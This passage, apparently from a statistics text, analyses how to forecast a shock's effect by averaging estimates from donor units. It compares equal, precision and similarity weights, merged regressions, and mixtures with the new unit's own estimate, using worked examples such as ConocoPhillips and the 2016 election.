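Correlations among human experts are often much higher than 0.32. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors were as correlated as their judgments, averaging all thirteen forecasts would reduce variance only as much as averaging about 1.6 independent ones. The errors may have been less correlated, because people who all follow real changes in advertising will make similar forecasts even if their errors are independent.

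Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured the floor by drawing random groups from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1968 to 2023, and averaging each group's forecasts. As the groups grew, the mean squared error levelled off at about 80 per cent of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60 per cent for inflation. Groups of five to ten achieved most of the improvement. The formula explains why. Averaging $n$ sources instead of using one achieves a share $1 - 1/n$ of the possible reduction, whatever the correlation, which is 80 per cent with five sources and 90 per cent with ten.

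Donors differ from the experts in Clemen and Winkler's model, who all estimate the same quantity, so that any error they share makes their average less accurate. Each donor has its own effect, and the new unit may share whatever those effects have in common. The equivalent number therefore measures the value of a donor pool only when the new unit is independent of the donors.

### Several events in one series

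Repeated shocks to one firm are likely to have correlated effects, because the firm may be unusually sensitive to bad news. If the forecast is for the same firm, this correlation extends to the new unit and makes the donors more useful. If the forecast is for a different firm, the donors' estimates reflect a sensitivity that the new firm may not share.

Shocks that occur close together also share market conditions. Suppose that three of five donor episodes come from one month, as in the ConocoPhillips pool, and that their estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the other two. The average of all five then has a variance $(5 + 6\times0.5)/25 = 0.32$ times that of one estimate, so the pool is equivalent to 3.1 independent donors. With a correlation of 1, it would be equivalent to only 2.3, because the simple average would count the same information three times. Averaging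 the three first and treating the result as one donor would raise that to 3.

The estimates can be correlated even when the true effects are not. If one regression contains two shocks, each with its own indicator, both predictions use the same ordinary periods. With thirty such periods and one explanatory variable at its mean on both shock days, the correlation between the sampling errors is 0.03. If the variable is four standard deviations below its mean on both days, the correlation is 0.36, because an error in the estimated slope distorts both predictions in the same way.

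This overlap can help when the donor is a recent shock to the new unit itself. If chance makes the estimated constant 1 dollar too high, the unadjusted forecast is 1 dollar too high and the donor's estimated effect is 1 dollar too low. With a single donor, the two errors cancel in the adjusted forecast.

### Choosing donors with the new unit's own data

The donor average can depend on the new unit's data even when the series are independent, because the forecaster may use that data to choose or weight the donors. Matching on a lasting characteristic that influences the effect is useful, because units with higher expected effects then get higher donor averages. Matching on recent outcomes is riskier, because the noise in those outcomes can affect both the donor average and the unadjusted forecast.

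Suppose the available donors form two groups with expected effects of 1 and 3, while the new unit's expected effect is 2. The forecaster looks at the new unit's average level over thirty days and picks the second group if it seems high and the first if it seems low, but only chance moves this average. If the noise is normal with variance 5 and the regression contains only a constant, the average has a mean absolute error of 0.33. When chance raises the average, the unadjusted forecast is therefore too high, and the forecaster also adds too large an effect estimate to it.

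The resulting covariance lowers the risk reduction by 0.65. Switching between groups also adds 1 to $V$. If $V$ would otherwise be 1.4, the risk reduction falls from 2.6 to about 0.95. If the forecaster had matched the groups the other way round, the covariance would have raised the risk reduction by 0.65, but the extra variance would still have lowered it by more.

Lin and Eck avoid the issue by treating the covariates that determine their weights as fixed, so the weights are fixed too. A forecaster can come close to this by choosing donors using facts recorded before the estimation period, such as a firm's debt a year earlier. A longer history also helps because it reduces the estimation error that the choice could be correlated with.

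Choosing donors after the outcome is known creates a much larger covariance. An analyst who tries several pools after Monday's close and keeps the one that fits best makes the donor average depend on the new unit's effect and on that day's noise. This lowers the measured error, but nobody could have achieved that reduction on Sunday, before the outcome was known.

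## Choosing the weights, and merging the data instead

A forecaster can give some donors more weight than others. As long as the weights $w_i$ sum to one, the risk reduction is still $\mu^2$ minus the squared bias and the variance of the donor average, so the best weights make the sum of those two terms as small as possible. For independent donors with expected effects $\mu_i$ and sampling variances $s_i^2$, that sum is

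$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\mu_i-\mu\Big)^2+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2\big(\tau^2+s_i^2\big).$$

Lin and Eck consider three sets of weights. The simple average gives each donor a weight of $1/n$. Inverse-variance weighting gives more weight to donors with precise estimates, and similarity weighting gives more weight to donors that together resemble the new unit.

The simple average is the best choice when all donors have the expected effect $\mu$ and equally noisy estimates. Any weighted average is then unbiased, and equal weights minimize the sum of squared weights. The simple average also spreads the risk of a bad estimate evenly. With five donors, an error of 5 dollars in any one of them moves the average by 1 dollar.

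### Weighting by precision

Inverse-variance weighting sets $w_i$ in proportion to $1/s_i^2$. This is the best choice if all donors have the same true effect, because their estimates then differ only because of sampling error. But when the true effects differ, even an estimate with no sampling error has a variance of $\tau^2$ around $\mu$.

To find the weights with the lowest variance, suppose that the forecaster moves a little weight from one donor to another. At the minimum, this must leave the variance unchanged, so $2w_i(\tau^2+s_i^2)$ must be the same for every donor. Therefore

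$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\tau^2+s_i^2}, \qquad V_{\min} = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/(\tau^2+s_i^2)} .$$

In *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning*, Guan, Parmigiani and Patil (2019) prove the general version for regressions with several predictors as Proposition 1. They note that the two formulas correspond to two kinds of meta-analysis, one that assumes a single true effect and one that lets the effect vary between studies.

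In the running example, $\mu$ is 2 and $\tau^2$ is 9. Suppose there are five donors, one with a sampling variance of 1, three with 5 each and one with 9.

| Weights | Precise donor | Each of the three middle donors | Noisy donor | $V$ | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| Proportional to $1/s_i^2$ | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.07 | −0.07 |
| Proportional to $1/(\tau^2+s_i^2)$ | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 2.70 | 1.30 |

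Inverse-variance weighting gives more than half of the weight to one donor, and the adjustment no longer lowers the risk. A forecaster who left out $\tau^2$ would not notice, because they would calculate the variance as 0.58. The best weights improve only slightly on equal ones, although the noisy donor's sampling variance is nine times the precise donor's. Unequal weights help little when $\tau^2$ is large compared with the differences in sampling variance.

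The best weights also require an estimate of $\tau^2$. A common method subtracts the average sampling variance from the sample variance of the donor estimates and replaces a negative result with zero. With normally distributed estimates, this gives zero for roughly one in six pools like the one in the table, and the weights then become inverse-variance weights. Guan and colleagues found in simulations that estimating the weights lost little accuracy if the variances could be estimated reasonably well, but they warn that estimates of between-unit variance are imprecise when there are few studies.

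For ConocoPhillips, the average loss was −4.38 dollars with inverse-variance weighting and −4.87 with equal weights, so inverse-variance weighting favoured the smaller losses. This may not be just chance, because a donor episode in a turbulent market is likely to have both a noisy regression and a large loss. If so, weighting by precision biases the average towards zero.

The weights are uncertain too. When Lin and Eck simulated new noise for the same five donors, the variance was 0.67 with inverse-variance weights and 0.42 with equal weights. Inverse-variance weights would have given the lowest variance in this exercise if the sampling variances were known. They probably did not because each simulation re-estimated the weights, and shifting weight between estimates as far apart as −0.92 and −7.06 changes the average considerably.

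In Lin and Eck's 20 simulation settings, the series varied in length so that precision weighting might help. But the mean misses from the two averages, which ranged from about 15 to 98, always differed by less than 2.

### Matching the new unit's characteristics

Similarity weighting is meant to remove bias, not to reduce variance. Lin and Eck choose weights that are non-negative, sum to one and bring the donors' weighted average covariates as close as possible to those of the new unit. Suppose that the expected effect is linear in the covariates, $\mu_i = a + \delta'x_i$, and that the match is exact, $\sum w_ix_i = x_0$. Then

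$$\sum_i w_i\mu_i = a\sum_i w_i + \delta'\sum_i w_ix_i = a+\delta'x_0 = \mu .$$

When the match is exact, the weighted average is unbiased for any $a$ and $\delta$, so the forecaster does not have to estimate them. Otherwise, its bias is $\delta'(\sum w_ix_i-x_0)$.

Suppose again that a firm's expected loss is 1 dollar plus 10 cents per percentage point of debt. The five donors have debt ratios of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent, and the new firm has a ratio of 30 per cent. The new firm's expected loss is therefore 4 dollars, and the donors' average is 5 dollars. Each estimate has a total variance of 6.5, as in the share example.

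| Weights on the five donors | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 1.30 | 2.30 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 0.32, 0.26, 0.20, 0.14, 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.54 | 1.69 |

The three middle rows all match the new firm's debt ratio exactly, but their variances differ by a factor of more than three. Using only the donor that looks most like the new firm is the worst choice in the table. Lin and Eck note that several sets of weights can match exactly and suggest a further criterion for choosing among them. The natural criterion is minimum variance, which gives the fourth row. The weights in the last row have a small bias but do better still, though finding them requires knowing how strongly debt affects the loss.

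Wang and Eck's software offers a practical version of this compromise. Its measure of covariate mismatch can include a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which discourages putting most of the weight on a few units. They point out that penalizing the sum of absolute weights would have no effect, because that sum is always one when the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

### The effective number of donors

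When all donors have the same total variance, the variance of the weighted average is that variance times the sum of squared weights. The average is therefore as precise as a simple average of

$$n_w = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

independent donors. This number equals $n$ for equal weights and 1 when a single donor has all the weight. The weights in the fourth row of the table amount to 3.3 donors. The variance condition becomes $n_w > (\tau^2+k\sigma^2)/\mu^2$, so the forecaster has to compare the effective number of donors, not the number in the pool, with the required minimum.

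For ConocoPhillips, similarity weighting put 0.727 on the November 2014 oil-supply episode, 0.273 on the closure of Washington Mutual and nothing on the other three. The squared weights sum to 0.60, equivalent to about 1.7 equally weighted donors. In the rerun by Wang and Eck, the same two episodes received weights of 0.637 and 0.363, equivalent to about 1.9 donors. Neither would be enough in the running example, which requires more than 3.5, but in the ConocoPhillips data the expected effect is large enough for any weights to meet the condition.

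Concentrating the weights still increases the variance. Lin and Eck report a variance of 0.56 for the similarity-weighted average, again with the donors held fixed. Adding the between-unit variance, about 3.9 times 0.60, raises it to 2.9, compared with 1.2 for the simple average. The two averages are almost the same, at −4.81 and −4.87 dollars. One formula in the 2020 preprint omits this increase because it uses the variance of the simple average to calculate the risk reduction from similarity weighting, which must be another slip.

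### When no exact match exists

Non-negative weights can only produce averages within the donors' range. If the new firm has a debt ratio of 10 per cent, the closest match puts all the weight on the donor with 20 per cent. This leaves a bias of 1 dollar and a variance of 6.5, so the squared bias plus the variance is 7.5. Leaving the forecast unadjusted would give 4, the square of the new firm's expected loss of 2 dollars.

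Negative weights would allow an exact match. With weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the donors' weighted average debt ratio is 10. Predicting the new firm's loss from a regression of the estimated losses on the debt ratio would give the same weights. But their squares sum to 1.10, so the variance is 7.15, which is also worse than not adjusting. This approach would also require the relationship to stay linear beyond the donors' range.

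With several covariates, the new unit can lie outside the region formed by the donors' weighted averages even if each of its covariates is within the donors' range. The weighted averages of two donors form a line segment, those of three a triangle, and those of $n$ a region with at most $n-1$ dimensions. If there are at least as many covariates as donors and the covariates vary continuously, the probability that the new unit falls in that region is zero. Lin and Eck's sufficient condition for unique weights is also that there are at least as many covariates as donors, so when it holds, the exact match that their unbiasedness result requires will almost never exist.

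The ConocoPhillips application has five covariates and five donors. After Lin and Eck put the covariates on a common scale, the best match was 3.44 from the new unit, or about 1.5 standard deviations per covariate. This is a poor match, and they cite a warning by Abadie and colleagues against using such weights when the fit is poor. Matching on the shock day's covariates, such as that day's stock index, also requires values that a forecaster may not have yet. Wang and Eck leave it to the analyst to check that every value was available in time or to supply a forecast.

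The simulations show the same problem. With 25 covariates and at most 25 donors, exact matches were practically impossible. Although the covariates influenced the effects, the simple average had a smaller mean miss than the similarity-weighted one in 14 of the 20 settings. Similarity weighting did better in five, four of which had 10 or 15 donors and little other variation in the effects. With ten donors and the largest between-unit variation, the mean miss was 88.8 with similarity weights, 72.3 with the simple average and 79.3 without adjustment. The difference in any one setting is uncertain with so few replications, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if the weights increase the variance and remove only part of the bias.

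Similarity weighting is therefore most useful when a few covariates explain much of the difference in effects and the new unit lies well within the donors' range. Adding covariates that do not influence the effect makes matching harder without reducing the bias.

### Volatility after a shock

Lundquist and Eck apply similarity weighting to the volatility of a financial asset, meaning the variance of its returns. They use a standard model called GARCH, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and on the square of yesterday's unexpected return. In its simplest form, with a shock added, the model for the variance $h_{i,t}$ is

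$$h_{i,t} = \omega_i + a_i e_{i,t-1}^2 + b_i h_{i,t-1} + \lambda_i D_{i,t}, \qquad \lambda_i = \mu_\lambda + \delta'x_i + u_i ,$$

where $e_{i,t}$ is the unexpected return, $D_{i,t}$ marks the shock period and $\lambda_i$ is the unit effect. Part of that effect depends on covariates, and the rest, $u_i$, is specific to the unit. The forecaster estimates $\lambda_i$ in each donor and adds the weighted average to the new unit's variance forecast.

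Instead of squared error, they measure accuracy with the quasi-likelihood loss,

$$\frac{h}{\hat h} - \log\frac{h}{\hat h} - 1 ,$$

which depends only on the ratio of the true variance $h$ to the forecast $\hat h$. This makes errors in calm and turbulent markets comparable. A forecast of half the true variance has a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of twice the true variance a loss of 0.19, so underestimates count for more. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is still the expected variance, so the donors should still estimate an expected effect, but $\mu^2 - V$ no longer measures the gain.

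Lundquist and Eck state that the adjusted forecast converges to the new unit's true variance as the series grow longer, provided that the weighted donors match its covariates exactly. This is not true if the effects have a unit-specific part. Even if the forecaster knows every donor's effect and all the other parameters exactly, the adjusted forecast differs from the true variance by

$$\sum_i w_iu_i-u_0, \qquad \text{with variance} \qquad \sigma_u^2\Big(1+\sum_i w_i^2\Big),$$

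where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the unit-specific parts. The length of the series does not appear in this expression. Suppose that each $u_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and that there are two equally weighted donors. The forecast is then exactly right only if both donors have the same $u$ as the new unit, which happens a quarter of the time. The proof overlooks this because it inserts an estimate of the new unit's own effect and lets it converge, although no data on that effect exist.

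The proof also requires each donor's estimated effect to converge to its true effect. A longer history cannot ensure this when the shock lasts only one period. If the donor's sample ends on the shock day, the estimate comes essentially from that day's squared return, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the true variance when the noise is normal. Lundquist and Eck acknowledge elsewhere that estimates from one data point per series are highly variable.

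They also infer from the convergence result that a correctly specified adjustment eventually outperforms the unadjusted forecast. In one counterexample, the ordinary variance is 1, one shock in ten raises it to 11, and the others have no effect. With a single donor whose effect is known exactly, the expected loss is 0.76 without adjustment and 0.82 with it. A large donor pool would make the forecast 2 and lower the expected loss to 0.45. As with squared error, a positive expected effect does not justify adjustment if the donor average is too variable.

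Their simulations are hard to reconcile with convergence. Each setting had about 500 runs, using series of three to ten years of daily data. The adjusted forecast won more often when the covariates had a stronger influence on the shock. When that influence was strong, a larger unit-specific part made the adjusted forecast win less often. In series this long, that would not happen if the forecast were close to its supposed limit.

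### The 2016 US election

The main application is a forecast of the volatility of a fund that holds shares in large US financial firms on 9 November 2016, the day after Donald Trump's election. The donors were the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Lundquist and Eck fitted the model to almost four years of data before each election and matched the donors on nine covariates, including oil prices, interest rates and the fund's own recent volatility. They compared the forecast with that day's realised variance, the sum of squared five-minute returns.

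The weights were nearly equal for 2004 and 2012 and close to zero for 2008, so the pool amounted to about two donors. Because the estimated effect for 2004 was close to zero, the adjustment was roughly half the effect estimated for 2012. The adjustment reduced the loss from 2.35 to about 0.007. These figures imply that the realised variance was about five times the unadjusted forecast but within about 12 per cent of the adjusted one.

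The simple average did worse because it included the large effect for the 2008 election, held during the financial crisis. Lundquist and Eck take this as a warning against simple averaging. But they also report that dropping that election greatly improved the simple average, so most of the benefit seems to have come from excluding one unsuitable donor.

They tested how much the result depended on their choices by adding the UK's 2016 Brexit referendum as a donor and then leaving out one donor, one covariate, both or neither. Of the fifty resulting forecasts, 49 had a lower loss than the unadjusted forecast. The other gave nearly all the weight to 2004, made almost no adjustment and had the same loss as the unadjusted forecast.

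The result was more sensitive to the date of the Brexit shock. When Lundquist and Eck assigned the market's reaction to 23 June, the day of the vote, the loss was 0.014 with all donors and covariates included. Moving it to 24 June raised the loss to 0.29, and the forecast was then about 2.4 times the realised variance. The later date seems more natural, because the outcome of the vote became clear overnight after the polls closed. Lundquist and Eck left Brexit out of the main analysis, citing uncertainty about its timing. Even the poorer forecast was far better than no adjustment, but the near-perfect forecast depended on which episodes counted as similar.

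### One regression for all donors

The alternative to weighting separate estimates is to fit one regression to the merged data. Guan and colleagues compare the two methods for predicting outcomes in a new study from several earlier ones. In their model, each study's coefficients vary randomly around common means and are unrelated to the predictors. Least squares then estimates those means without bias whether or not the data are merged, so the methods differ only in variance. As before, the new study's own deviation from the means adds the same amount to both risks, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The lagged outcomes discussed earlier violate the assumption that coefficients are unrelated to the predictors, and can bias the merged regression.

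The case of one predictor and no constant shows how the methods are related. Let $Q_i$ be the sum of the squared predictor values in donor $i$, so that its estimate $\hat\beta_i$ has sampling variance $\sigma^2/Q_i$. The merged estimate is

$$\hat\beta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sum_i Q_i\hat\beta_i}{\sum_i Q_i},$$

which is the average with inverse-variance weights. Merging therefore has the same weakness. It minimises the sampling error but can give too much weight to a few donors when the true coefficients differ. For $n$ donors, the variances of the two estimates are

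$$V_{\text{average}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_i\frac{1}{Q_i}, \qquad V_{\text{merged}} = \tau^2\,\frac{\sum_i Q_i^2}{(\sum_i Q_i)^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i Q_i}.$$

Unless all the $Q_i$ are equal, merging has the smaller sampling term and the larger between-unit term. The two variances are equal when the between-unit variance is

$$\tau_*^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i 1/Q_i-1/\sum_i Q_i}{\sum_i Q_i^2/(\sum_i Q_i)^2-1/n}.$$

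Merging predicts better below this transition point, and the simple average predicts better above it. For two donors with sampling variances of 3 and 1, the transition point is 2, as the table shows.

| Between-unit variance | Variance, simple average | Variance, merged regression | Variance, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 5.96 |

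With one predictor, an average with the best weights is never worse than the merged regression, because merging is one of the possible weightings. With several predictors this isn't guaranteed, because the merged regression can rely on different donors for different coefficients, while an average of whole regressions applies a single weight to all of a donor's coefficients.

The theorems of Guan and colleagues cover any number of predictors, with matrices in place of the $Q_i$. If all the varying coefficients have the same variance, there is a single transition point between merging and averaging. If their variances differ, there is a transition interval instead, and merging is better below it while averaging is better above it. Both results assume the weights are fixed in advance.

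The transition point has a simple limit when there are many donors, each with $N$ observations of one normally distributed predictor with mean zero and variance $v$:

$$\tau_*^2 \to \frac{\sigma^2}{(N-2)v}.$$

The right-hand side is also the expected sampling variance of the coefficient in one donor's regression. In this case, the forecaster should average if the true coefficients vary more across donors than a single donor's estimate varies through sampling error, and merge if they vary less. With $N = 40$ and both variances equal to 1, the limit is 0.026, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.16 in the true coefficients. For $p$ independent predictors of this kind, if all the coefficients vary, the same calculation gives $N-p-1$ in place of $N-2$.

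With one predictor, choosing the wrong method raises the variance only slightly. For $N = 40$ and many donors, merging lowers the variance by 5 per cent if the coefficients are identical and raises it by at most 5 per cent if they differ. With ten predictors, both figures are about 28 per cent. The choice matters most when each donor has few observations per predictor, or when some donors have much more data than others.

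### Simulations and a test on real data

Guan and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with four training studies and four test studies of 40 observations each, using predictor values from real ovarian-cancer data. They increased the differences between studies in steps and ran 1,000 replications at each. The transition occurred where the theory predicted for least squares and for ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. The lasso, which sets some coefficients to zero, and small neural networks had similar transition points. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted considerably worse and showed no transition in the range tested.

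Ridge regression complicates the comparison because shrinkage makes its estimates biased. When each study has fewer observations than predictors, adding studies eventually removes the bias of the merged regression but not the bias of the averaged regressions. Guan and colleagues therefore expect merging to predict better with enough small studies, even if their coefficients differ. *Multi-Study Boosting* (2022) extends the theory to boosting, which builds a prediction by repeatedly fitting the remaining errors, and finds that boosting's transition point also depends on bias.

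The test on real data used gut bacteria to predict women's cholesterol levels. In one comparison, Guan and colleagues split 151 samples from a Chinese diabetes study into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The estimated between-unit variance was $0.005^2$, far below the least-squares threshold of $0.266^2$, so the theory predicted that merging would have the lower prediction error. In the other, they trained on the Chinese study and a European one with 145 samples and tested on a third study. The estimated variance was $18.3^2$, above the threshold of $15.2^2$, so the theory predicted that averaging would do better. Both predictions were correct, for ridge regression as well as least squares.

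This evidence is encouraging but limited. The parts of a single study differ only by chance, so merging should do better there, as the theory predicts. The second comparison is more informative, but it estimated the between-unit variance from only two studies and tested on 32 samples from 13 women. The estimated variance was about 1.4 times the threshold, and the error in that estimate could easily be larger than the margin.

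### What merging can add for shock effects

Merging the data helps less when the aim is to estimate a shock effect. Suppose the merged regression has a single coefficient for the shock but separate ordinary coefficients for each donor. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, the shock coefficient is the inverse-variance average of the donors' separate estimates, with weights proportional to $1/k_i$. The $k_i$ are often close to 1, so this average is usually close to the simple average.

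The forecaster can also merge the ordinary coefficients, which may improve the prediction for the shock period. But merging cannot remove a donor's noise in that period, so it can only reduce $k_i$ towards 1. In the earlier example with thirty ordinary periods, merging would gain almost nothing when the explanatory variable is at its mean, but could remove about a third of the sampling variance when the variable is four standard deviations away.

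But if the true slopes differ, the merged slope is wrong for each donor, and a large movement in the variable magnifies the error. When the variable is measured in standard deviations and many donors keep their own constants, merging the slopes removes $16\sigma^2/30$ of sampling variance per donor and adds 16 times the between-unit variance of the slope. Merging helps only if that between-unit variance is less than $\sigma^2/30$, the sampling variance of one donor's slope.

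## When the new unit has data of its own

If the effect has already occurred in the new unit, the forecaster can estimate it from that unit's own data. The alternative to the donor average is then the unit's own estimate instead of zero, so the between-unit variance matters instead of the expected effect.

### Why differences between units now matter

Suppose the new unit has $T$ observations that contain information about the effect, and they give an unbiased estimate $\hat\alpha_0$ with sampling variance $s/T$. For a regression coefficient, such as the response of a firm's sales to its prices, $T$ is the number of periods in the regression. For the effect of a one-day shock, $T$ is the number of earlier shocks to the same firm, and the formula requires the effect to be the same each time.

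The two estimates miss the new unit's actual effect by

$$\hat\alpha_0-\alpha_0 \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\alpha-\alpha_0=(\hat\alpha-\mu)-(\alpha_0-\mu).$$

The unit's own estimate has an expected squared error of $s/T$. The donor average has one of $V+\tau^2$, provided that it is unbiased for $\mu$ and independent of the new unit. Borrowing from the donors is therefore better only if

$$\tau^2+V<\frac{s}{T}.$$

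The between-unit variance cancelled in the comparison with a forecast of zero because neither forecast contained information about the new unit's deviation from the expected effect. The unit's own data contain that information, so only the donor average has the error $\alpha_0-\mu$. The expected effect $\mu$ drops out of this comparison because neither estimate is biased towards zero.

In the running example, $\tau^2$ is 9 and ten donors give $V=1.4$, so the donor average has a risk of 10.4. Let $s$ be 100, so that each donor's sampling variance of 5 comes from twenty observations. The new unit's own estimate has a variance of 11.1 with nine observations and 10 with ten, so the donor average has lower risk only when the unit has nine observations or fewer. With unlimited donors, that limit would rise only to eleven, because the between-unit variance of 9 would remain.

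Bias and dependence change the break-even point. If the donors' mean effect is off by 2, the risk of the donor average rises to 14.4, and it beats the new unit's own estimate only when that unit has six or fewer observations. If the true effects of all units, including the new one, have a correlation of 0.5, the donor average also picks up part of the new unit's deviation. Its risk then falls to $4.5+9.5/10=5.45$, and it beats the unit's own estimate up to eighteen observations.

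### The best mixture of the two estimates

The forecaster can also average the two estimates, with weight $\lambda$ on the unit's own and $1-\lambda$ on the donor average. These weights sum to one, so the mixture is not pulled towards zero as partial adjustment was. If the errors of the two estimates are uncorrelated, the risk is

$$\lambda^2\,\frac{s}{T}+(1-\lambda)^2(\tau^2+V).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

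$$\lambda^*=\frac{\tau^2+V}{\tau^2+V+s/T},\qquad \text{lowest risk}=\frac{(\tau^2+V)\,s/T}{\tau^2+V+s/T}.$$

With twenty observations, the unit's own estimate has a risk of 5 and the donor average has a risk of 10.4. The best weight on the unit's own estimate is $10.4/15.4=0.68$, which gives the mixture a risk of 3.4. Giving the donor average about a third of the weight lowers the risk by about a third, even though the donor average has about twice the risk of the unit's own estimate.

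| Own observations | Risk, own estimate | Risk, donor average | Best weight on own estimate | Risk, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 0.34 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

Dividing $s$ by the lowest risk gives $T+s/(\tau^2+V)$. The donor pool is therefore equivalent to $100/10.4=9.6$ extra observations on the new unit, however many the unit already has. Even an unlimited pool is equivalent to only $s/\tau^2=11.1$ observations, which is a large addition if the unit has five observations but negligible if it has five hundred.

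A rough guess at the weight is often good enough. Weighting the two estimates equally gives a risk of 3.85 at 20 observations, and the result has lower risk than the unit's own estimate up to 28 observations.

These risks are averages over possible new units, so they can be small even when losses for unusual units are large. For a unit whose effect lies at distance $d$ from $\mu$, the risk of the donor average is $d^2+V$. The next table uses twenty observations, the best mixture from above, and true effects with a standard deviation of 3.

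| Distance from the expected effect | Own estimate | Donor average | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 37.4 | 6.2 |
| 9 | 5 | 82.4 | 11.0 |

If the effects are normally distributed, the donor average beats the unit's own estimate for 47 per cent of units, and the mixture beats the unit's own estimate for 90 per cent. For the other 10 per cent, the mixture does worse than the unit's own estimate, but by far less than the donor average does.

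### The general result

In a regression, several coefficients can differ between units at once. Pesaran and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Quantitative Economics* in 2026, derive the corresponding comparison for that case. They forecast every unit in a panel, either from its own regression or from a merged one, and average the squared errors over units. With many units and $T$ periods each, the two averages are approximately

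$$\text{individual: }\ \bar\sigma^2+\frac{h}{T},\qquad\qquad \text{merged: }\ \bar\sigma^2+\Delta .$$

Here $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average noise variance, which no method can avoid. The term $h/T$ is the added risk from estimation error, and $\Delta$ is the added risk from ignoring differences between units. They correspond to $s/T$ and $\tau^2$ in the simple case. No term corresponds to $V$, because with unlimited units the merged coefficients have no sampling error.

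With strictly exogenous predictors, $h/T$ is the average over units of the earlier $k_i\sigma^2$ minus $\sigma^2$, so it grows as the predictors move away from their means. With one predictor and equal noise variances, it is twice as large when the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean as when it is at its mean, and five times as large at two standard deviations.

The cost of differences between units has two parts. Let $z$ hold a unit's predictors and $d_i$ the deviation of its coefficients from the mean coefficients. Then

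$$\Delta=\text{average of }E(z'd_i)^2-q'Q^{-1}q,$$

where $q$ is the average of $E(zz'd_i)$ and $Q$ the average of $E(zz')$. The first part is the average squared error from using the mean coefficients for every unit. The second part is zero unless the coefficients are related to the predictors. It lowers the cost because the merged regression then settles on the single set of coefficients that best fits all the data, not on their mean.

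In the earlier example, half of the units have a $\phi$ of 0.5 and half have a $\phi$ of 0.9. Forecasting every unit with the mean coefficient of 0.70 adds $0.13\sigma^2$ to the mean squared forecast error on average, while the merged coefficient of 0.82 adds only $0.085\sigma^2$. Merging therefore gives better forecasts on average here, even though it misses the mean coefficient, as Pesaran and Smith showed. But only the persistent units benefit. Their added error falls from $0.21\sigma^2$ to $0.03\sigma^2$, while that of the other units rises from $0.05\sigma^2$ to $0.14\sigma^2$.

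Measured relative to the individual forecasts, the extra squared error from merging is

$$\frac{\Delta-h/T}{\bar\sigma^2+h/T}.$$

As $T$ grows, $h/T$ goes to zero and this ratio approaches $\Delta/\bar\sigma^2$, which cannot be negative. With long enough histories, individual forecasts are therefore at least as accurate on average as merged ones, however many units are merged. In the example with two values of $\phi$, merging raises the squared error by 8.5 per cent in the limit. If each unit keeps its own constant under both methods, merging is more accurate only for histories of up to about twelve periods, though this figure relies on a large-sample approximation that is rough for such short series.

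*Inference for Forecasting Accuracy* treats the slopes as fixed numbers instead of random draws and gives a formula for the gap between the two average risks with any number of units. The gap has three components: the variance of the individual forecasts, the squared bias of the merged forecasts and the variance of the merged forecasts. With $N$ units, the individual variance shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ and the merged variance in proportion to $1/(NT)$, so the merged variance soon becomes negligible by comparison as $N$ grows. Choosing between individual and merged forecasts is difficult mainly when the slopes differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt T$, which is also the order of the sampling error in one unit's estimated slope.

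### The optimal weight in a panel

Pesaran and colleagues also derive the best common weight on the individual forecasts:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\Delta-\psi/T}{\Delta+h/T-2\psi/T}.$$

Without $\psi$, this is the earlier formula with $\Delta$ in place of $\tau^2+V$. The term $\psi/T$ is the average product of the two methods' estimation errors. It is zero when the predictors are strictly exogenous, because each unit's own estimate is then correct on average whatever its coefficients are. In an autoregression, the short-sample bias can make the two errors move together. They then offset each other less, so mixing helps less. If the covariance were 1 in the example with twenty observations, the best weight would rise only from 0.68 to 0.70, but the lowest risk would rise from 3.4 to 3.8.

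Regression residuals can't stand in for the noise when estimating $\psi$, because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the predictors by construction and the estimate would always be zero. Pesaran and colleagues instead split each unit's history in half and fit a regression to each half. Since the bias is roughly proportional to $1/T$, the half-sample estimates have about twice the bias of the full-sample estimate. Subtracting the full-sample estimate from the average of the two half-sample estimates therefore gives an estimate of the full-sample bias.

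They use the same weight for all units because a separate weight for each unit would be very imprecise when histories are short. They also test unit-specific weights, which require that the predictors be strictly exogenous and that the coefficients be unrelated to the predictors.

### Empirical Bayes estimates

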